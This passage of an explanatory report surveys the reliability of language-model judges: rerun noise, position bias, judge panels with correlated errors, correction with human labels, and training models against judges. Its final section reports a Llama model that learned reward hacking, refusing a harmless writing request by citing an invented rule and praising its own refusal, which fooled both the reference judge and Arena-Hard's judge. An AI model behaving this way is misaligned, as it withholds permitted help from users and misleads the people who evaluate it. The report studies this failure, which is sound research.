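| *LFQA-HP-1M* | 3 | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |
| *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | 3 | GPT-4o mini and three open-weight models | 0.8% to 4.1% |
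| Wang and colleagues | 4 | Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | GPT-4o | 11.7% |

Results for sets of three and four replies aren't directly comparable, because a set of four contains four sets of three. If each set of three independently had a 3% chance of failing, 11.5% of the sets of four would contain a failure.

In most of the failures that Wang and colleagues counted, the judge called A and B a tie and B and C a tie but preferred A to C, rather than ranking the three in a circle. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites research that attributes 85% to 90% of transitivity failures to ties. A careful judge could also produce this pattern if A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C, because each gap may be too small to notice while the gap between A and C is large enough.

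Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's failures from 11.7% to 2.8% by adding up the judge's probabilities for each verdict across the two orders and choosing the verdict with the highest total. Some of this reduction is automatic, because the method produces fewer ties. But the method also raised the share of verdicts that matched human-checked labels from 78.7% to 81.5%.

Averaging makes circles much less of a problem for whole models. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models in all pairs, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and found no circle among their overall win rates. Smaller inconsistencies remained, such as GPT-4 Turbo tying with GPT-4o but beating Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, when GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time.

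Such differences can move close models up or down when the baseline changes. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with all 20 baselines, and on average 61% kept their rank between any two baselines. Small reorderings can change many ranks, because each swap of neighbours changes two. In a list of 20, four separate swaps would change the rank of eight models and still leave a Kendall correlation of 0.96.

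Comparing every pair of models removes the need to choose a baseline. In this test it raised the Kendall correlation with the human ranking from 0.82 to 0.86, with length control in both cases. Xu and colleagues also tried a method modelled on Swiss chess tournaments, in which a new model mostly meets opponents of similar strength. It needs about five opponents instead of 19 to place a model in a ranking of 20, and it worked almost as well as comparing every pair.

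Circles matter more when a developer ranks several replies to a single prompt, because the judge may not have a consistent order for them. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* found low overall rates of circles, but at least one circle on 33% to 50% of the documents, depending on the judge. On the worst document, 30% of one judge's sets of three were circular.

### The same setup, run again

Yorke tested repeatability by having a fixed version of GPT-4.1 judge the same replies three times on one day in October 2026. The replies came from GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline, o3-mini, and answered the 500 hard prompts in Arena-Hard 2.0. The judge used the default instructions and a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove randomness.

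The scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Between two runs, an average of 21.2% of prompts changed outcome (win, tie or loss). Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched winners.

Chance would produce a small change in the total. If each of the roughly 105 changed prompts moved one step on the five-level scale in the same direction, the score would shift by 5.3 points. If each was equally likely to move up or down, the typical net movement would be the square root of 105, or about ten steps, which is half a point. The actual differences were between 0.5 and 1.2 points.

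The unstable prompts were mostly close calls. Yorke used one run to measure how strongly the judge preferred one side and the other two to count changes. The outcome changed on 43% of prompts where the judge had no net preference, 34% where it leaned by half a step, and about 5% where it leaned by a step and a half or more.

Small changes in the total score can move a model several places. Using Arena-Hard's own scoring and its published judgments of 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs. Its rank shifted because several models near it scored within about two points of each other. A developer who ran the benchmark only once could have reported either 7th or 11th place.

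The 21.2% figure isn't typical of all judges or model pairs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on ten models' replies. On the original Arena-Hard prompts, the share of verdicts that differed between two runs was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These may be underestimates, because the hosting service might sometimes have returned a stored answer instead of running the judge again.

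Differences in design help to explain the gap. Yorke chose two models that were almost equally strong, which produces many close comparisons, while Ayyagari included some much weaker and stronger models. Each of Yorke's outcomes also combined verdicts from both orders, so a change in either verdict could change the outcome. Combining verdicts can account for only about half of the 21.2%, since at least a tenth of the single verdicts must have changed.

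### Changing the judge's instructions

Some outcomes change even when the same setup is rerun. To measure the effect of new instructions, Yorke therefore subtracted the average test–retest disagreement of the old and new setups from the disagreement between them. With instructions that put accuracy first, outcomes differed from the default on 26.9% of prompts. Rerunning the two setups unchanged altered 21.2% and 19.3% of outcomes, or 20.2% on average, which leaves an excess of 6.7 points.

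| Change to the default instructions | Change in score | Outcomes changed | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.2% | – |
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Give only the verdict | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |
| Put accuracy first and give only the verdict | −4.0 | 46.6% | 35.0 points |

Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed which prompts GPT-4.1 mini won but hardly changed its score. Judging instructions with different priorities can therefore give a model the same score for partly different reasons.

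The coding description had a small effect, mostly on the maths prompts, which it described incorrectly. On the coding prompts alone, its effect was indistinguishable from that of a rerun.

Asking the judge for only its verdict had by far the largest effect. The judge called ties on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%, and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by about four points. This change also removed the instructions to write an answer first and to look for mistakes, so the missing explanation may not be the cause.

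The judge became much more repeatable when it gave only the verdict, with test–retest disagreement falling to 5.6%, or 2.0% if it also put accuracy first. But repeatability alone is a bad reason to choose a setup, because a judge that always called a tie would be perfectly repeatable and useless.

In Yorke's 17 runs, which covered all eight combinations of instructions, only 26.4% of prompts had the same outcome every time. Those outcomes may reflect clear cases or the same mistake repeated in every run, since most of the prompts had no correct answer to check against.

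### Distant models, close models and single replies

In these audits, comparisons are most reliable between models that are far apart in the rankings. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, Ayyagari found the same models in the top one, three and five in all ten runs, and no model switched between beating the baseline and losing to it. Of the 15 results Ayyagari listed that one would expect from the models' reputations, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one, 12 held in every run. The two Claude Sonnet models were less consistent judges, and their top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

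A stable order can still be wrong, but for distant models judges and people usually agree as well.

Models with similar scores are harder to order. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the benchmarks could not reliably separate four to six of the nine pairs of adjacent models in Ayyagari's ranking of ten. Most of this uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts and would remain even if the judge always gave the same verdict on the same answers.

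Yorke's figures support the same conclusion. The differences between reruns imply that judge noise gives a single score a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, while Arena-Hard's confidence interval for GPT-4.1 mini implies a total standard error of about 1.2 points. On those rough numbers, eliminating judge noise through repeated judgments would narrow the interval by only about 6%, while doubling the number of prompts would narrow it by 29%. A developer with two close versions of a model should therefore pay for more prompts before more reruns, and compare the versions directly.

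Noise in a verdict on a single reply does not average out, because there are no other prompts to average over. Developers use single verdicts as training data, to flag replies for safety review, and to find prompts on which a new version of a model got worse. If they compare two versions using one run of each, many of the apparent changes may be noise from the judge.

Repeating the judgment helps. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the judge's verdict over 50 trials with 95% probability. A low temperature also helps. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% of the time at temperature one. For training data, keeping only clear preferences takes less computation than repetition, and these preferences rarely change on a rerun, but this discards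 the close cases.

However, a majority vote gives only the judge's most common verdict, which may be wrong. One of Yorke's prompts was a programming problem with three worked examples, so anyone could check the answers by running the programs. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three examples and o3-mini's passed all three, yet in May the default judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. The verdict reversed when Yorke repeated the run in August.

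## 2026: Whether a different judge or several judges give a sounder ranking

Studies from 2026 only partly support the common advice for developers who distrust a judge, which is to switch to a newer one or add judges from other companies. Newer judges are much better at spotting wrong answers but hardly better at matching people's preferences. Adding a second judge helps mainly by revealing when the first is bad, and a panel cancels only the biases that differ between its members. Human labels can show which judge to trust and can correct its scores, but using the judge then reduces the number of human labels needed by less than its agreement rate suggests.

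### Five judges and 4,000 votes

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles from 2025. The battles involved nine models, and a single visitor had picked one of the two replies in each battle. Every judge saw each pair of replies in both orders, and if its two verdicts differed, the result counted as a tie.

Han and Kim registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting these verdicts. They expected judges to disagree with people on many individual battles (a median kappa below 0.6) but still rank the models in nearly the same order as people did (a median Kendall correlation above 0.8). The median kappa was low as expected, at 0.22, but the median correlation was only 0.67.

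| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall correlation with human ranking | Model pairs in the human order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 of 36 |
| Majority of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 32 of 36 |

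The kappas understate how often the judges agreed with the votes, because the sample left out tied votes and every tie from a judge therefore counts as a disagreement. If each judge chose the two sides about equally often, the figures imply that Flash-Lite matched the vote on about 70% of the battles it didn't call a tie. Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, matched it on about 54%, barely better than chance.

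Luna's result may not be typical of its model family, because Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that cutting reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither the accuracy nor the leniency of ten judges. But those judges checked answers against a reference, which is easier than comparing chat replies, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not test them with reasoning turned off.

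Nine models is also a small sample, and the human ranking largely grouped them by company. The four models from Google and OpenAI took the top four places, and Anthropic's three took the bottom three. How a judge rated these three companies' models overall therefore largely determined its correlation with the human ranking. Han and Kim had planned to include a sixth judge, an open-weight model, but dropped it for practical reasons after seeing the Anthropic judges' results.

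### Newer and larger judges

Anthropic's two larger judges, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, matched voters less well than the smaller, older Haiku 4.5. Both larger judges ranked Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine models, for example, while voters ranked it seventh. This could be self-preference, or larger judges may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, an explanation Han and Kim suggest but did not test.

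Norman and colleagues' study of 21 judges makes the second explanation plausible. The table shows three generations of OpenAI judges and their agreement (kappa) with human preferences on MT-Bench and with objective correctness on JudgeBench.

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

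In two years, agreement on correctness nearly doubled, while agreement on preference stayed the same. Norman and colleagues suppressed the newest judges' built-in reasoning, so these judges may do even better in normal use.

A judge weaker than the models it ranks can reverse their correct order, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt showed theoretically in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024). This is a good reason to want a judge at least as capable as those models. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and is right on 80 of 100 questions. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on those 80 and 15 more, so B is more accurate. But A shares the judge's wrong answer on 15 questions and B on only 5, so the judge gives A 95 and B 85. A chat judge doesn't grade purely by its own answer, but it will tend to mark down correct replies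 that contradict its own mistakes.

How a judge ranks against other judges depends heavily on the test. Among the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but ranked 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Dev, Sloan and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, reported a similar pattern in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which compared four judges on tests of safety, persuasion and agents' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most variable results of the four when grading student essays and the least variable when spotting harmful content. The RAND tests used only 10 to 16 examples per benchmark, so they are weak evidence about any particular judge.

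Newer judges aren't reliably less biased by position either. Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair of replies in both orders and measured how far its rate of choosing the first reply was from 50%. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 4.5 for the older GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, released a month apart, had gaps of 0.2 and 12.5 points.

Repeating a judgment does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias, 19.2 points, but a test–retest reliability of 0.99. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend that developers measure position bias and repeatability together, and test a judge on both preferences and correctness.

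### When a second judge agrees

A developer without human labels can still check a conclusion by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with their three low-cost judges on the 23 pairs of models where human votes clearly favoured one side. They measured coverage, the share of those pairs on which the judge's verdicts also clearly favoured one model, and precision, the share of those clear verdicts that matched the voters' choice.

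| Source of the conclusion | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 (96%) |
| Flash-Lite | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 (96%) |
| Luna | 14 of 23 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite agree | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 (96%) |
| Haiku 4.5 and Luna agree | 8 of 23 | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 of 23 | 7 of 8 (88%) |

Average precision rose from 80% with one judge to 90% when two had to agree, as the researchers had predicted. But the whole gain came from discarding Luna's mistakes. A developer who started with Haiku's conclusions and kept only those that also appeared in Luna's results would have kept 7 of the 22 correct ones, along with the one wrong conclusion, which all three judges produced.

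When Haiku and Luna give the same verdict, a developer can't tell from that alone whether the second judge is a good check or a poor judge that happens to agree. Frequent disagreement is more useful because it shows that at least one judge is unreliable, though not which one.

The same trade-off between precision and coverage appeared when judges were used to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that two judges agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the real outcomes. Keeping only the cases where two panels were each unanimous raised kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, to 0.39 with the real outcomes, but it left predictions for only 21% of the tests. Han and Kim note that in the Arena team's twelve-judge analysis, voters agreed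 with a unanimous panel only 60.6% of the time.

Collecting more verdicts from the same judge does not make up for a poor choice of judge. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably identified the voters' favourite on 22 of the 23 pairs. Twenty-five human votes per pair did so on only 15, because individual human votes are noisier. But Opus 5.5 failed on eight pairs and Luna on 16 at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair.

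### Shared bias or noisy votes?

If judges make different mistakes, combining them should help. Han and Kim tested this on 2,351 battles where all three low-cost judges picked a winner. Multiplying the judges' individual rates of disagreement with the vote showed that all three would disagree with it on 3.5% of battles if their disagreements were independent. All three actually disagreed with it on 15.8%.

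This is weaker evidence of shared bias than it looks, because each battle has only one vote. A visitor may have preferred the reply that most people would reject. Three good judges would then all disagree with the vote, and the test would count this as a shared error.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 25% of votes go to the reply that most people would reject, and each judge independently picks that reply 14% of the time. Each judge then disagrees with 32% of votes, so the independence formula predicts that all three disagree with the vote on 3.3% of battles. The actual rate in this example is 16.1%, mostly from battles where the vote went to the reply most people would reject. These figures are close to the study's, even though the judges in the example share no bias.

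It is unclear whether as many as a quarter of votes are that unusual. On MT-Bench, two voters agreed on 81% of untied first-turn comparisons, which would mean only about 11% of votes were unusual. If each judge still disagreed with about 32% of votes, noise alone would make all three disagree on only about 6% of battles, leaving nearly two-thirds of the 15.8% unexplained. But the MT-Bench models were further apart in quality, so voters had less to disagree about. Han and Kim see signs that noise accounts for a substantial part of the joint disagreement. When they averaged over many battles, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23, and joint disagreement was rarer where voters had a clearer favourite. Separating the two explanations would require several votes on each battle.

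### How correlated errors shrink a panel

Each extra judge adds much less when the judges share errors. Suppose every judge picks the better reply on 80% of prompts. In one case, the judges' errors are independent. In the other, all of them are wrong on the same 10% of prompts because they share a flaw, such as favoring confident mistakes, and their remaining errors are independent.

| Judges voting | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared blind spot |
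|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% |

A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula gives k effective votes if the judges' errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. In the blind-spot example φ is 0.44, so nine judges count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two effective votes. Adding more judges can't raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.3.

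Real judges come close to this example. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven companies on deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each question, so the majority label was far less noisy than a single Arena vote. The correlation between judges' errors averaged 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. On 1,000 pairs of replies from RewardBench, a task closer to Arena-Hard's, the average correlation was 0.44, which gives 1.99 effective votes.

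The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence questions, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such case would be expected if they were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 for two judges from the same company and 0.39 on average for judges from different ones. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

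More complex ways of combining the votes didn't solve the problem. *Who can we trust?* (2026) proposes giving less weight to judges whose probabilities appear less reliable, which should help when some judges are noisier than others. But no set of weights can recover the right answer when every judge is wrong. The stable methods that Kohli tried, including one that used the correct answers to set the weights, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

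Three things make these results less bleak for panels. First, some of the sentence questions are ambiguous, so a reasonable answer can count as an error. On the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes. Second, two effective votes can still help, because in the blind-spot example nine judges make half as many mistakes as one. Third, the best single judge did about as well as Kohli's panel or better on every task, but a developer needs labels to identify that judge. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the sentence questions, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points on average.

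### Where a panel helps

Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes most random errors, so a panel of judges improves a ranking mainly by cancelling biases for or against particular models. Han and Kim's data show when this works. For each company's models, they compared the win rate a judge gave with the win rate from human votes. The table gives the difference in percentage points, as a range across the five judges and an average.

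| Models from | Least favourable judge | Most favourable judge | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −11.0 | +24.5 | +4.1 |
| Google | −11.4 | +15.5 | +6.8 |
| OpenAI | −7.4 | +12.5 | +2.7 |
| Mistral | −15.9 | −6.6 | −12.2 |
| Alibaba | −19.0 | −3.2 | −12.0 |

The judges disagreed widely about Anthropic's models, and averaging their ratings removes most of the resulting error. All five rated Mistral's and Alibaba's models lower than voters did, so averaging leaves a gap of 12 points. The voters may have overrated those models, but a panel built to predict votes would still mispredict the votes for them.

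The original case for panels rests on this kind of cancellation. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) used three small judges, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, to rank models on Arena-Hard's prompts. The panel's Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4 and 0.68 to 0.73 for the panel's members alone. GPT-4 had ranked another version of itself second, while voters ranked that version fourth. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much to run as GPT-4 Turbo. In a ranking of nine models, the improvement over GPT-4 would amount to agreeing with voters on two more pairs out of 36, so it is encouraging but not precise. Arena-Hard's makers also saw a gain in 2024 when they combined two judges.

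Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight model families in *Who Judges Matters* and found that judges favoured replies from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the make-up of a panel of judges altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel that balanced the families. If two of a benchmark's three judges come from one company, the panel will favour that company's models.

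Replacing some of the most accurate judges on a panel with less accurate ones can make the panel slightly more accurate. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges still supplied only about two effective votes on sentence questions like Kohli's. They then took the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them. The best swaps replaced judges ranked in the top six for accuracy with judges ranked 15th or lower. These swaps made the panel's errors 25% to 56% more diverse, by a measure related to effective votes, and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Finding the right replacements takes labelled data.

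Studies can also make panels look better than they are by comparing them with people unfairly. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a test that compared the average of five judges with the average of three people, but compared a single person with only one colleague. The panel seemed closer to human opinion than the single person was, but this advantage disappeared on the more subjective criteria when both were compared with the same human average.

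Training a judge on human preferences may be a better use of effort than adding more untrained judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested how well eight judges matched people's preferences about advertising in chatbot replies. In two held-out tests, the judges' majority vote matched those preferences 47.9% and 50.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single judge. A small Qwen model trained on human preferences reached 50.5% and 55.8%.

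### Correcting a judge with human labels

Human labels can also correct a judge's score directly. Suppose a judge compares a new model with the baseline on 10,000 prompts and gives the new model a win rate of 62%. The developer then draws another 200 prompts at random from the same source and has both people and the judge compare the two models' answers.

| | Judge: model wins | Judge: model loses | Total |
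|---|---|---|---|
| People: model wins | 93 | 15 | 108 |
| People: model loses | 29 | 63 | 92 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

On these 200 prompts, the model's win rate is 61% when scored by the judge and 54% when scored by people, so the judge overrates the model by about seven points. Subtracting seven from the 62% on the large set gives a corrected win rate of 55%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives an unbiased estimate however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the labelled prompts are a random sample.

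The correction reduces the score's bias but makes it less precise. The judge's uncorrected 62% is probably several points too high, although its standard error is only half a point because it rests on 10,000 prompts. The corrected figure has a standard error of 3.3 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 54% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the judge adds very little precision.

A refinement makes better use of the judge. It corrects the human figure by only part of the difference between the judge's win rates on the large and labelled sets. Here the judge's win rate is one point higher on the large set, which suggests that the labelled prompts were slightly harder for this model than usual. Adding 56% of that difference, the best share for these data, raises the human figure from 54% to 54.6%, with a standard error of 2.9 points. That is as precise as about 290 human labels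 without a judge.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead models the judge's two error rates. In the table, the judge counts 86.1% of the model's wins and 31.5% of its losses as wins. At those rates, a reported win rate of 62% corresponds to a true win rate of about 55.8%, close to the other estimates.

The developer has to repeat the labelling for each model, since the judge may overrate one and underrate another. This is necessary even when the judge has a high agreement rate. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge that agrees with people on 85% of prompts can still get a model's score wrong by up to 15 points if all its errors are in the same direction.

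### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any such correction can help. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- Every human label and every verdict takes one of two values, such as win or loss.
- People label a random sample of prompts.
- The method gives an unbiased estimate of the model's score and uses only the labels and verdicts, without modelling which prompts the judge finds hard.
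- The judge agrees with people on at least half of the prompts, but no more often than the model succeeds. If the model gives a good answer 90% of the time, the judge is right at most 90% of the time.

Under these assumptions, using a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it gives. A developer who would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

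The share of labels saved depends on the correlation ρ between labels and verdicts, and can't exceed ρ². The fourth assumption keeps ρ² at or below one-half. Suppose a model gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge is right about 900 of the 1,000. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 bad answers and wrongly rejects 100 good ones. Only half of its rejections are then correct, ρ² is 0.44, and the judge saves at most 44% of the labels.

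The fourth assumption often fails in a chat benchmark, because a model that wins half its comparisons scores 50%, and most judges agree with people more often than that. The theorem then sets no limit on the saving, but the saving still depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. If two models are evenly matched and the judge errs equally often in each direction, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one.

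| Judge's agreement with people | Most labels it can save |
|---|---|
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 64% |

So even in this case, a judge needs to agree with people on more than 85% of comparisons to save over half of the human labels. Flash-Lite, the closest match to voters in Han and Kim's study, agreed with them on about 70% of the battles it decided. Dorner and colleagues calculated that the best possible saving for GPT-4 on MT-Bench was below half for all six models.

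A judge can save more labels when it is much better at judging than the model is at answering. On MMLU, strong judges saved more than half of the labels when they assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The same could hold for new models on tasks where checking an answer is far easier than producing it, or where a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. By an extension of the theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three-quarters of the labels.

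## 2026: Models trained against a judge climb Arena-Hard

In March 2026, researchers at Meta and Yale reported that a small Llama model, trained with a judge's scores as its reward, had tied with OpenAI's o3 near the top of Arena-Hard 2.0. The model had learned to mislead judges, and its trick also worked on a judge not used in its training. Style control did not remove the advantage. Unlike the null model of 2024, which researchers built on purpose, this exploit emerged from ordinary reinforcement learning. Later studies measured similar failures on maths problems, where a script can check the answers, and one of them predicted which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first.

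### How optimising a score can lower quality

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a grader scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking is when the model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the grader. Measuring it with human raters is expensive because they would have to rate new replies throughout training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by using a large "gold" model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller models to predict its preferences. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked the scores the gold model gave its replies. The gold score rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

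The simplest way to optimise is to draw n replies and keep the one that the small model scores highest. The gain in gold score then followed

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far the selected replies have moved from the model's ordinary ones, α is the initial benefit and β is the damage from moving too far. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 replies. With 60,000 replies, the gain falls to 1.16, even though the small model gives the chosen reply a higher score. The formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d), also rises and then falls.

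Random error in the small model can't easily explain the fall. If its score were true quality plus normally distributed noise, choosing replies with higher scores would always raise the expected quality, though by less than the scores rise. The fall must have another cause, such as a kind of reply that the small model consistently overrates.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models gave better results. They also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model being trained drifts from its original behaviour. This had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applied their design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

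### A training judge and a reference judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, applied the same design to chat. The reference judge, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B, scored replies from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scored examples, then used the fine-tuned models as training judges.

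Some of the training judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, then received higher rewards for matching its scores more closely. For example, a judge that gave a 5 where the reference judge gave an 8 received a reward of 1 − 3²/9², or 0.89. An invalid score received −1.

The researchers next trained three chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. For each prompt, the chat model wrote eight replies and the training judge scored them. Training then made the above-average replies more likely and the below-average ones less likely. The reference judge scored only the model's replies to 1,000 separate test prompts, to check whether the improvement was real.

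Training for 1,200 steps with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs because the judge had to write out its reasoning for every reply.

### Two kinds of reward curve

By the end of training, most of the chat models scored close to 9 out of 9 with their training judge, whether or not that judge reasoned. Their scores from the reference judge depended on which kind of judge they were trained against.

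With non-reasoning training judges, the reference scores rose and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse and raised the peak, but every model ended up severely reward hacking, even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference scores kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. A developer who saw only these curves would probably have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

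### What the model had learned

One test prompt asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused, citing an invented rule against such requests, and praised its own refusal. The reference judge treated the rule as real, rated the refusal as correct, and gave the reply 9 out of 9. The researchers read over 100 of the model's replies and found that it used this strategy consistently.

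So reward hacking happened with both kinds of judge, but the reference judge detected it only with the non-reasoning ones. This is probably because the reasoning judges were trained on the reference judge's reasoning and picked up some of its weaknesses. A reply that exploited such a weakness would get undeserved high scores from both.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges only with rewards for accurate scores, without the imitation stage. These judges agreed with the reference judge almost as well on ordinary replies, but the chat models trained against them again scored badly with the reference judge. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

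| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference scores during chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning, no imitation | 85.1 | Hacking, as above |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning, no imitation | 86.0 | Hacking, as above |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

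The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than one point in agreement, yet training against them produced opposite results. A judge's agreement on ordinary replies therefore predicts poorly how well it will work as a training reward.

The 8-billion-parameter judge in the table wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per reply. Chat models trained against versions that wrote about 200 or 43 tokens got lower reference scores, and the 43-token version allowed more of the ordinary kind of hacking. More reasoning seems to have prevented the easier exploits but not one that also worked on a stronger judge.

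### The Arena-Hard results

Arena-Hard 2.0 tested whether the exploit would work outside the training setup. Its judge, GPT-4.1, had no role in the training and compares two replies instead of scoring one. The prompts also come from a different source.

The researchers entered the Llama model described above and a second Llama model, which they had trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared replies in pairs. Each reply's reward was the share of the other replies to the same prompt that it beat. Training took about six times as long because each prompt's eight replies form 28 pairs.

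| Model | Creative, style control | Creative, raw | Hard, style control | Hard, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on comparisons | 90.8 | 99.2 | 86.2 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on single scores | 89.6 | 85.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.5 | 66.9 | 47.9 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4 | 31.8 | 8.2 | 8.7 |

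The last row shows a much larger Llama model that NVIDIA tuned. Both small models beat it by more than 50 points on creative writing. The one trained on comparisons also matched o3 on hard prompts, where its confidence interval overlaps with o3's. Without style control, it came first on both sets.

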